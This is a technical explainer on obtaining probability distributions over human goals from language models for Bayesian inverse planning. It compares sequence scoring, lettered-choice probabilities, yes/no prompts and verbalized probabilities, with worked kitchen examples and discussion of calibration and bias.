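# Getting a probability distribution over human goals from a language model

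## What a prior over goals is for, and what makes one usable

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to do from what they have done so far. People do this constantly, and engineers want household robots and software assistants to do it too. A single action rarely reveals the goal, because the same action can serve many goals, so an observer also needs some expectation about which goals are likely. A goal prior expresses that expectation as the probability of each candidate goal before the observer takes the person's actions into account. Researchers used to write these probabilities by hand, but more recently some have taken them from language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. There is more than one way to get these probabilities from a language model, and the results often disagree.

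### From an action back to a goal

Planning runs from a goal to actions: somebody who wants tea works out which steps lead to tea. Bayesian inverse planning runs the other way, from the steps to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a model of how humans make sense of one another's actions. The observer lists candidate goals, asks how probable the observed action would be for a person pursuing each one, and weights the answers by the goal prior. For a goal *g* and an action *a*, Bayes' rule reads

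$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here *P(g)* is the prior and *P(a | g)* is the likelihood, the probability of the action given the goal. The posterior, *P(g | a)*, is the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the action. The denominator sums over every candidate goal so that the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a person walks into a kitchen to make tea (prior probability 0.5), make coffee (0.3) or wash up (0.2). The person then fills the kettle. Someone making tea would do that with probability 0.6, someone making coffee with probability 0.5 (some use a coffee machine instead), and someone washing up with probability 0.2 (some have only cold water from the tap).

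| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Make coffee | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Wash up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.3. They can exceed one because each describes a different imagined person. The priors must sum to one because they divide the probability among one person's possible goals.

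Filling the kettle barely separates tea from coffee. It moves the odds of tea over coffee from 5:3 to 2:1, so most of tea's lead comes from the prior. Suppose the person then reaches for the coffee jar, an action with likelihood 0.7 under the coffee goal and 0.05 under each of the others. Using the old posterior as the new prior, the observer now gives coffee a probability of 0.86. An observer who started with equal probabilities for all three goals would give it 0.90. The two observers differed more after the kettle alone, when the first gave tea 0.61 and the second gave it 0.46. The prior therefore matters most early on, before an action that clearly favors one goal, which is also when a helper could still save the person some work.

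In a working system, a planning program supplies the likelihoods. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) estimate the minimum cost *Q* of reaching the goal by starting with each available action, and make the action's probability proportional to exp(−β*Q*). A larger β favors lower-cost routes more strongly. For example, if cost is counted in steps, and one first move leads to tea in four steps while the only alternative takes five, the shorter route has a probability of 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.95 when β = 3. People also hesitate and backtrack. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore model a person who does a limited amount of searching for a plan, acts on the partial plan and then thinks again. This lets the observer infer the right goal even from a plan that fails.

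### Where the prior comes from

Researchers have put much less work into *P(g)*, because most experiments had a short list of goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses three trophies on a game-show obstacle course, and makes the probability of each inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it, so nearer trophies are more likely. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which studies animated characters whose goals an audience has to guess, gives every hypothesis the same probability to reflect ignorance.

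Equal probabilities are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how the goals are listed. In the kitchen, each of the three goals gets one third. If tea is split into black tea and green tea, the same rule gives tea one half, though nothing in the kitchen has changed. Goals that people can describe in ordinary language have no natural point at which the splitting stops. If the list is endless, equal probabilities are impossible, since any fixed positive number added forever exceeds one. A rule based on distance avoids that problem, but the number of steps to the sink carries no information about how often people wash up before breakfast.

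The set of possible goals can also be too large to weight by hand. In the game Block Words, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. Earlier studies gave the observer 5 to 20 candidate words. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told participants only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 such words, depending on the scenario. The researchers fitted the prior to data on how often English words occur, which works because the goals are words. There is no comparable data on how often people in kitchens want to descale the kettle, fill a hot-water bottle or make instant noodles.

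A language model is the nearest thing available to that missing table. Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) explicitly proposed using one this way in *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind* ("theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others want and believe). They object that Bayesian models had mostly handled small, fixed sets of goals that the modeler specified in advance. They suggest that people bring to a scene both an informed prior, which varies with the context, and "proposals", a way of coming up with goals worth considering. They gave a language model the context and built it into inverse planning as a stand-in for both. They report that language models were usefully informative in both roles, compared with what they call a structural baseline prior.

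The conference proceedings contain only a one-paragraph abstract of this work. It reports little beyond the direction of the result, and gives no figures, no model name and no explanation of how the team turned the model's output into probabilities. The result is good evidence that the idea is workable, but it gives no indication of which way of extracting the probabilities is best.

Other researchers have used language models for related jobs in inverse planning. In NIPE, Ying and colleagues use one to translate a verbal description into code, and an ordinary planner does the rest. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, uses language models as likelihoods to infer goals from ambiguous instructions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham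 (2025) have the model generate both the hypotheses and the likelihoods. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot system in which the model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the prediction with what the person did. The motive is much the same across this work, which is to avoid depending on hand-specified goal spaces. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies that dependence as a shared limitation of the older Bayesian systems.

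The posterior is proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. A system can therefore guess goals well even if its prior is bad, and finding out whether the prior is good requires testing it by itself.

### Four tests of a prior

The probabilities in a usable prior must sum to one over mutually exclusive goals, stay the same when someone rewords a goal, match how often people have each goal, and be above zero for every possible goal.

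Making the probabilities sum to one is easy because Bayes' rule divides by the total anyway. Kitchen priors of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same posterior as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Making the goals mutually exclusive takes more care. If the list includes "make a hot drink" as well as tea and coffee, every tea drinker is counted twice, and dividing by the total doesn't correct the double count, though it makes it harder to notice. People also combine goals, such as washing a cup while the kettle boils. Finally, the probabilities can sum to one even when the list omits what the person wants. Designers can reduce this problem by adding a catch-all goal for everything unlisted.

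Wording matters because a program has to refer to each goal by a description, and the same goal can be described in several ways, such as "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea". Suppose rewording halves the score for tea, from 0.5 to 0.25, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Once the kettle is taken into account, tea and coffee tie at 0.44 each. An assistant that would have fetched the teabags now has no reason to prefer them to the coffee, even though nothing about the person has changed.

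Whether the numbers match real frequencies is a question with a large literature, under the name of calibration: of the things given a probability of 70%, about 70% should happen. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it for a classifier, a program that picks one label from a fixed set and attaches a confidence to its pick. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*, its picks with confidence *p* are right with probability *p*. A finite set of predictions cannot confirm that for every possible value, so in practice researchers report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence. For each bin *B* they take the gap between the share of correct picks, acc, and the average confidence, conf. Then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

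$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a program makes 100 guesses about people in kitchens. It makes 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. It makes the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, so there is no gap. Its ECE is the average gap weighted by each group's share of the guesses, which is (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.09.

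This measure uses only the top answer, so it can miss large errors in the rest of a goal prior. Suppose people's goals split 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 between tea, coffee and washing up, while the program's prior is 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. Its top answer is tea, with confidence 0.5, and tea is right half the time, so the ECE is zero. But once the person fills the kettle, the program gives coffee a probability of 0.06 when it should be 0.31.

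Inverse planning uses the probability of every goal, so a prior's whole distribution needs to be calibrated. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) defines this to mean that, among all the cases where a model gives the same full list of probabilities, each option turns out right as often as its probability implies. This guarantees that the top answer is calibrated too, but the reverse does not hold, as *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) points out. Checking the whole distribution requires many cases with the same full list, and *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes this full version as almost never used in practice because it is so hard to compute. A good published calibration score for a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model would make a good goal prior.

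Baan and colleagues suggest comparing distributions directly by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The faulty kitchen prior above is 0.25 away from the truth. They used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged how one sentence bears on the other, often disagreeing. An ideal predictor that reproduced the human vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model fitted to the task. This absurd result arises because ECE was scored with the majority vote as the only correct answer. The ideal predictor always picks the majority label, but its confidence is only that label's share of the votes, so it looks underconfident.

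The same mistake with goals is to score a prior against the most common goal instead of what each person went on to do. The true kitchen prior would then be right every time with confidence 0.5, giving it an ECE of 0.5, even though its ECE against what people did is zero.

The same experiment shows that a repair can greatly improve the ECE while bringing the distribution only slightly closer to human judgments. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to sum to one. This flattens the distribution when the temperature *T* is above one and sharpens it when *T* is below one. At *T* = 2, the kitchen prior becomes roughly 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human judgments fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Temperature scaling never changes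 the order of the options, so it cannot correct a prior that ranks washing up above coffee when coffee is more common.

Even a perfectly calibrated prior can be of little use if it doesn't reflect how often people have each goal in the situation at hand. A program that gives the same probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in every kitchen at every hour might be perfectly calibrated over a year and still be a poor guide at seven in the morning, if that is when most people want coffee.

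A prior of zero is the one fault that no amount of observation can correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a goal with prior zero also has posterior zero, and that posterior becomes the prior for the next action. Suppose the list gives no probability to filling a hot-water bottle, and the person, having filled the kettle, takes a hot-water bottle out of a drawer. Suppose also that this action has a likelihood of 0.9 under the missing goal and 0.001 under each of the other three. The program still gives tea a probability of 0.61, as it did before the action. If the hot-water bottle had started at 0.01, with the other priors scaled down to fit and a likelihood of 0.6 for filling the kettle under that goal, its posterior would now be about 0.92. Statisticians call the advice to keep zero for logical impossibilities Cromwell's rule.

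A goal can also get zero probability by accident. A program may round a small probability down to zero, or draw too few samples to include a rare goal. Inference can also produce zeros. The 2020 system of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tracks a limited number of weighted hypotheses and prunes those with low weight, so it needs a special step that proposes goals close to the current state of the world and brings discarded ones back. That step draws only on the original list of goals, so it can't add a goal that was left off the list.

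### What a number from a language model may mean

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Programmers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called token log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied. If "make" has probability 0.2 and "tea" after it has probability 0.3, the phrase "make tea" has probability 0.06, and its log-probability is −1.61 − 1.20 = −2.81.

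A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers normally then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. They train it first on examples of instructions with good responses, and then, in preference fine-tuning, towards answers that people or a reward model prefer. Preference fine-tuning can damage calibration, and it also changes what the token probabilities represent. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses this second effect and argues that researchers keep treating quite different quantities as one.

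A value of 0.5 for "make tea" may be the probability that the model continues the sentence "She went into the kitchen to" with those words. That probability describes text, which is a skewed record of life because writers leave out the obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Washing up could easily be a common goal in kitchens that stories rarely mention.

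The number may instead estimate what people do, which is what a goal prior needs. In that case, it means that half of the people who walk into a kitchen like this one are there to make tea.

The probability may instead express the model's confidence in its own answer, which can differ from the share of people who have the goal. For example, 0.95 might be the right confidence in the statement "tea is the most common goal here" even when only half the people want tea.

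This confusion is easiest to fall into when a researcher asks a fine-tuned model what the person is about to do and reads the token probabilities of the reply. A model is right most often if it always names the most common goal, so one trained to give correct answers should put nearly all its probability on "tea", even though tea is right only half the time. Wagner and Abend argue that calling this gap a calibration failure is a category error, because the two numbers were never meant to agree. Their argument is convincing when the model is asked a question. It is weaker for a base model continuing a story, because nobody has asked for a best guess, but the skew in what people write down still affects the model's probabilities.

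Researchers get a goal prior from a language model in three ways. Sequence scoring adds up the token log-probabilities of each goal description and converts the totals back into probabilities. A verbalized probability is a number the model writes out as text, such as "tea 50%, coffee 30%". Sampling frequency is the share of answers that name each goal when a program asks the model the same question many times. Scoring and sampling use the same token probabilities if the program samples at a temperature of one, but with sampling, researchers can count "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea" as the same goal. A verbalized probability does not depend on how likely the model is to write "make tea", and is only as accurate as the model's judgment about people.

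## The case for reading token probabilities

A language model already assigns a probability to every phrase, including any description of a goal, so on this view a researcher who wants a goal prior should simply read those probabilities. If the researcher instead asks the model what the person probably wants, the model must also turn its probabilities into a stated answer, and it can do this badly even when the probabilities are good. Reading also involves no random draws, and it gives every goal a probability above zero, because the formula that produces token probabilities never outputs exactly zero.

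### Measuring instead of asking

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) made this argument about linguistics, where researchers had begun testing models by asking them whether sentences were grammatical. To find out whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the same words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities in the model's reply. Both methods would give the same numbers if the model did the second task perfectly, but it might not.

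Hu and Levy compared direct reading with three wordings of the question in each of four experiments. They used six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The first experiment tested how well the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 passages from news articles. The second used 395 pairs of endings, one plausible and one not, such as an archer releasing an arrow or an interview. The other two used 735 pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. In one of these, Hu and Levy asked the models about each sentence separately, and in the other they showed both sentences and asked for a 1 or a 2.

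Direct reading nearly always did best. The correlation between the direct scores and the prompted ones weakened as the task and the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Exceptions included the archer pairs, where the GPT-3.5 models did relatively well when prompted. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They do not reject prompting altogether, and they acknowledge that they tried few wordings, few models and no worked examples.

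The argument only partly applies to goals. Most of these tests had a right answer and a wrong one, and the direct method passed by giving the right one a higher probability. A goal prior also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. If people make tea only slightly more often than coffee, a model that gives tea 0.9 and coffee 0.1 ranks them correctly but overstates the difference.

### Adding up a goal's tokens

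Sequence scoring starts with a context *c*, such as "She went into the kitchen to". The program appends one goal description, runs the model over the whole text, and records the log-probability of each token in the description given everything before it. It adds these up, then starts again with the next goal. For a description made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the score is

$$S(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid c, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

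This is the chain rule of probability in logarithms, so exp *S(g)* is the probability that the model continues the context with exactly those words. Dividing by the total over the listed goals turns the scores into a prior:

$$P(g) = \frac{\exp S(g)}{\sum_{g'} \exp S(g')}$$

In the earlier example, "make" has probability 0.2 and is followed by "tea" with probability 0.3. If "coffee" follows "make" with probability 0.2, and "wash" has probability 0.05 and is followed by "up" with probability 0.4, then "make tea", "make coffee" and "wash up" have probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 (log-probabilities of −2.81, −3.22 and −3.91). Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.12, gives 0.50 for tea, 0.33 for coffee and 0.17 for washing up.

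Suppose the designer had written "wash up the breakfast dishes" instead. Every text that begins with those words also begins with "wash up", so the longer description can never score higher, and each extra token usually lowers the score a lot. If the three added words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the score falls by a factor of 100. Part of that fall is legitimate if the longer phrase describes a narrower goal, but if the designer meant the same chore, all of it is due to the wording.

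A common repair divides each total by its number of tokens before exponentiating:

| Description | Tokens | Total log-probability | Prior from totals | Average per token | Prior from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 2 | −2.81 | 0.60 | −1.41 | 0.39 |
| Make coffee | 2 | −3.22 | 0.40 | −1.61 | 0.32 |
| Wash up the breakfast dishes | 5 | −8.52 | 0.002 | −1.70 | 0.29 |

Averaging the log probabilities over tokens stops longer phrases like "washing up" from being penalized for their length, but the averaged score is no longer a log probability. Exponentiating it gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which measures how predictable a typical token in the phrase is. If only four endings are possible, each two tokens long with a probability of 0.5 per token, then each ending has a probability of 0.25 and the four probabilities sum to one. Their geometric means are 0.5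 each and sum to two.

Rescaling makes the averaged scores sum to 1 but leaves the odds distorted. Among goals with the same number of tokens *n*, averaging is identical to temperature scaling with *T* = *n*. The odds of tea over coffee fall from 1.5 to 1.22 only because each description has two tokens. When lengths differ, each goal in effect gets its own temperature. Adding predictable words can even raise a goal's score. If the tokens of "make a cup of tea" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.95 and 0.6, the phrase is about a sixth as probable as "make tea", yet its averaged score is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for "make tea".

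A phrase's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and the effect of length is one example. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, using 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When the two sentences in a pair differ very little in meaning, the difference in their probabilities is informative about grammar. Across unrelated sentences, probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, because so much else varies. Somebody scoring goals needs the wording to stay fixed while the meaning changes. "Make tea" and "make coffee" come close to this, but "make tea" and "descale the kettle" differ too much in wording. A goal's probability can also be split among different ways of phrasing it, which lowers the probability of each one.

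### One letter per goal

The lettered format removes the length problem by making every answer one token long. The prompt describes the situation, lists the goals as A, B, C and so on, and asks which one is most likely. The program then reads the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Fine-tuned models may begin a reply with something other than a letter, so researchers often end the prompt with words such as "My answer is".

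*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known example from robotics. It describes KnowNo, a planner for robots that receive ambiguous instructions, such as being told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The researchers first considered scoring each possible next step by the summed log-probabilities of its words. They rejected this score because it depends heavily on length, and it did badly in their tests. In KnowNo, the language model instead proposes four steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model's probabilities for the letters A to E are used as the scores.

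KnowNo applies conformal prediction to these scores. This statistical method picks a cutoff from past cases with known answers, in this case about 400 scenarios. If the designer wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the method sets the cutoff so that the right option clears it about that often. The robot acts when only one option clears the cutoff and asks a human when several do. The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, provided new situations resemble the past ones, but worse scores make the robot ask more often. In tests in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials. A method that treated the same scores as true probabilities had to ask in 81% to choose the right plan equally often. The scores were evidently useful for ranking the options but less reliable as probabilities, which is what a goal prior needs.

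Hu and Levy would count the lettered format as prompting, since they read the probability of a "1" or a "2" in their last experiment. Later replies to them have therefore mostly compared two ways of using token probabilities, reading the whole sentence and reading a label. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models with up to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Sentence probabilities were more accurate on grammar than prompted answers in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models at or above that size.

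The two methods also agreed much less than expected from their accuracy. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. A model's prompted answers also predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. This is evidence against treating the letters as the model's report of its sentence probabilities. The letters and the sentence probabilities seem to draw on partly different information, so agreement between them is a poor test of whether the letters make a good prior.

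The newest reply, Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), offers a reason why lettered choice can beat sentence probabilities. Pasternak tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. For example, someone asked who Phil gave a book to should stress "senator", not "book". Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the small ones, but the three best results all came from lettered choice, with Google's Gemma 4 31B highest at 95.3%. Pasternak suspected that models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, and that the low probability of these markers makes sentence probabilities harder to compare. When he replaced the markers with random strings of punctuation, sentence probabilities lost more accuracy than lettered choice did, and the number of cases in which lettered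 choice was significantly better rose from 5 to 12.

Candidate goals often have the same problem. An engineer's list may contain phrases that nobody would write in a story, which sequence scoring penalizes. In the lettered format, the odd phrase is part of the question, and the model only has to produce a letter. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, on inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all", direct probabilities were less accurate than prompting in nearly all the models and settings it tested. Hu and Levy's ranking of the methods therefore holds for small models but has not held up for large ones.

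### Bias towards letters and positions

The lettered format also has a problem: models can favor certain letters regardless of the answers attached to them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave models 1,000 exam questions with the right answers spread evenly over four letters. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. When they moved every right answer to A, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to choose C. In KnowNo, another GPT-3.5 model favored D and E over A and B, which raised the share of trials needing human help to 86%.

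To find the cause of the bias, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. This barely changed the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen answer nearly eliminated it. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from a preference for certain letter tokens, along with a less regular preference for certain positions in the list. They do not recommend removing the letters, because with open models that means going back to comparing length-averaged phrase scores, and accuracy usually fell.

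Newer models have less of this bias, though it has not disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer in each of the four positions and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When models answered immediately in English, the gap was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding five worked examples widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

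These figures come from exam questions, on which a capable model often puts nearly all its probability on one answer. A bias toward one option letter distorts a goal prior more when the probability is spread over several goals. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.5 for tea, 0.3 for coffee and 0.2 for washing up, and that it gives the letter A 1.5 times the weight it should. Tea then gets 0.60 if it is option A, but 0.45 if washing up is option A. The same bias would move an exam answer with a true probability of 0.98 by about one percentage point.

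The simplest fix is to ask several times with the goals in different orders and average the results. This takes one run of the model per goal, so three orders are enough for three goals, provided each goal takes each letter once. In the example, averaging recovers 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Zheng and colleagues propose PriDe, a method that needs less computation. It estimates the letter preferences from a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides them out of the probabilities for the rest. PriDe assumes that the preference for a letter does not depend on the order of the options.

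### A yes or no for each goal

A program can also prompt the model about one goal at a time and read the probability of "yes". This avoids the length problem and any effect of list order, but makes the goals harder to compare. Hu and Levy's models judged sentences better in pairs than one by one, at least where they beat chance. In Pasternak's test with random punctuation, yes/no answers were close to chance.

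Goals pose a further difficulty because a "yes" usually means that a goal is plausible, and plausible goals are not equally common. If a model answers "yes" to tea, coffee and washing up with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. This is close to a uniform prior, even though the model has made no mistake. The question has to be about how common each goal is, and even then the model has to judge each one without seeing the others.

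The best-known system to use this kind of question in Bayesian inference is LaMPP ("Language Models as Probabilistic Priors"), by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023). It uses GPT-3 to supply priors for three tasks and leaves the rest of the inference to ordinary probabilistic models. The first task is labeling objects in photographs of rooms. LaMPP gives GPT-3 sentences such as "A bathroom has a shower curtain", compares the probabilities of "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word, and rescales the results over all objects to get the probability of each object in each type of room. The second task uses the same question to guide a simulated robot looking for an object in a house. The third, dividing instructional videos into steps, uses sequence scoring. The prompt lists the possible actions, and the probability of each action's name after "The step after [this one] can be" sets the strength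 of the prior on that transition.

| Task and measure | Without the language model | With LaMPP |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling objects, average overlap with the true regions | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Finding an object, success rate averaged over object types | 52.7 | 66.5 |
| Dividing videos, share of true steps recovered, no data on step order | 44.4 | 45.7 |

The search task is the best evidence for the method, because it also tested the same robot with equal probabilities for every room. That version succeeded 52.1% of the time, so nearly all of the gain came from the prior. The gain was largest for objects that belong in particular rooms, such as televisions, and there was none for plants, which could be anywhere. In the photographs, the average gain was small, but the prior raised the score on shower curtains by 18.9 points. The original system had almost always mistaken them for window curtains.

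The video task, the only one with sequence scoring, improved only slightly. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3 was heavily biased towards repeating the actions in the order the prompt listed them, and that more than 20 different prompts gave mixed results. The tasks differ too much to settle which scoring method is better, but this bias shows that the order of a list can distort sequence scoring too, if the list is in the prompt. LaMPP's three tasks also tested priors over where things are and what step comes next, not over what a person wants. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closer in *MMToM-QA*, with questions such as whether a woman searching a kitchen is after a cupcake or a wine glass. However, they fine-tuned a language model on household activity and used it to judge hypotheses in light of her actions.

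### Who still returns the numbers

Sequence scoring needs the probabilities of words that the researcher chooses. OpenAI used to supply these, but Hu and Levy report that it withdrew the feature from one of its last suitable models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI still returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model writes, with up to 20 alternatives for each. That is normally enough to read the letters of a short list, but not to score sequences. If "wash" is not among the 20 most likely next tokens, the program gets no probability for washing up, and treating the missing value as zero would permanently rule out that goal.

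Even this limited access to log-probabilities depends on the model and its settings. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have not returned log-probabilities since OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return them with reasoning switched off, but a developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list is empty when the program also forces the reply into a fixed format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user with reasoning switched off got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but could not get them from GPT-5.4-mini. *Deprecation notice* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for OpenAI's old base models davinci-002 and babbage-002. Google's support has had gaps too. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting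 log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, though only through an interface that imitates OpenAI's.

The reliable way to get token probabilities is to use a model with public weights, because researchers can run it themselves and see every token probability. Song and colleagues used only such models for this reason, and Pasternak's 17 models all came from the open Gemma and Qwen families. The drawback is that this excludes the strongest models.

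Public weights do not fully solve the problem of reasoning models. Once such a model has written "so she is probably making tea", the letter for tea may have a probability of 0.99. That number depends on one particular chain of reasoning *r*. The probability of the goal given only the context is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

$$P(g \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\,P(g \mid c, r)$$

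Suppose half the chains end in tea and give it a final probability of 0.99, while the other half end elsewhere and give it 0.01. The overall probability of tea is 0.50, but a reading from any single chain will be far from that. A researcher has to sample many chains and average the readings, which removes the main convenience of reading probabilities.

The alternatives are to switch reasoning off or to ask the model to write out its probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, allow for both written numbers and token log-probabilities when extracting a model's beliefs. They found that models without reasoning were bad at updating those beliefs on new evidence, while recent models with reasoning updated them almost exactly in simple cases. Inverse planning can still use a model without reasoning, because an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule and the language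 model only supplies the prior.

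## The case for asking the model to state numbers

An engineer who wants to know how often people go into a kitchen to make tea can ask a language model for a number, called a verbalized probability. This works with any model that produces text, including reasoning models that no longer return log-probabilities, and a single reply can cover a whole list of goals.

The main argument for asking the model to state numbers is that the question is about people, whereas token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is. A model asked what share of people go into a kitchen to wash up can use what it has learned about meals, chores and dishwashers, and can allow for how seldom stories mention washing up. As with lettered options, the wording of the goal also matters less, because the model only writes a number next to it.

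Stated numbers also suit models that reason before they answer. The token probability of the final answer depends on the conclusion of one chain of reasoning, but the model can still write "tea 50%, coffee 30%, washing up 20%" at the end of a chain that favors tea. It can also write 0.1% for a rare goal that would appear in only about one in a thousand sampled answers.

This argument assumes that the written numbers reflect what the model has learned about people. The model was also trained on many sentences containing "70%", so it could write plausible percentages that have little to do with what people do in kitchens.

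### From arithmetic to a plain request

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) coined the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They objected that log-probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording can have a low probability even when the claim is almost certainly true. Someone who says that a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, not in that sentence. Lin and colleagues expected that a model would need training to express this kind of confidence, because different things are hard for models than for people, so a model cannot just copy human confidence.

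Lin and colleagues trained the largest version of GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer, and a confidence equal to GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 19% of a type right, they labeled every answer of that type "19%". They then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. They scored each probability by its squared distance from 1 if the answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong, so lower averages are better.

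| Source of the probability | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same probability for every question | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated numbers did better than the other methods on questions with several right answers, where the correct answers compete for token probability. Goals resemble these questions, since a person may plausibly want any of several things. Stated numbers did worse than the other methods when each question had one right answer. Even on the questions with several right answers, their mean squared error was 0.220, only a little better than the 0.25 that comes from writing "50%" every time.

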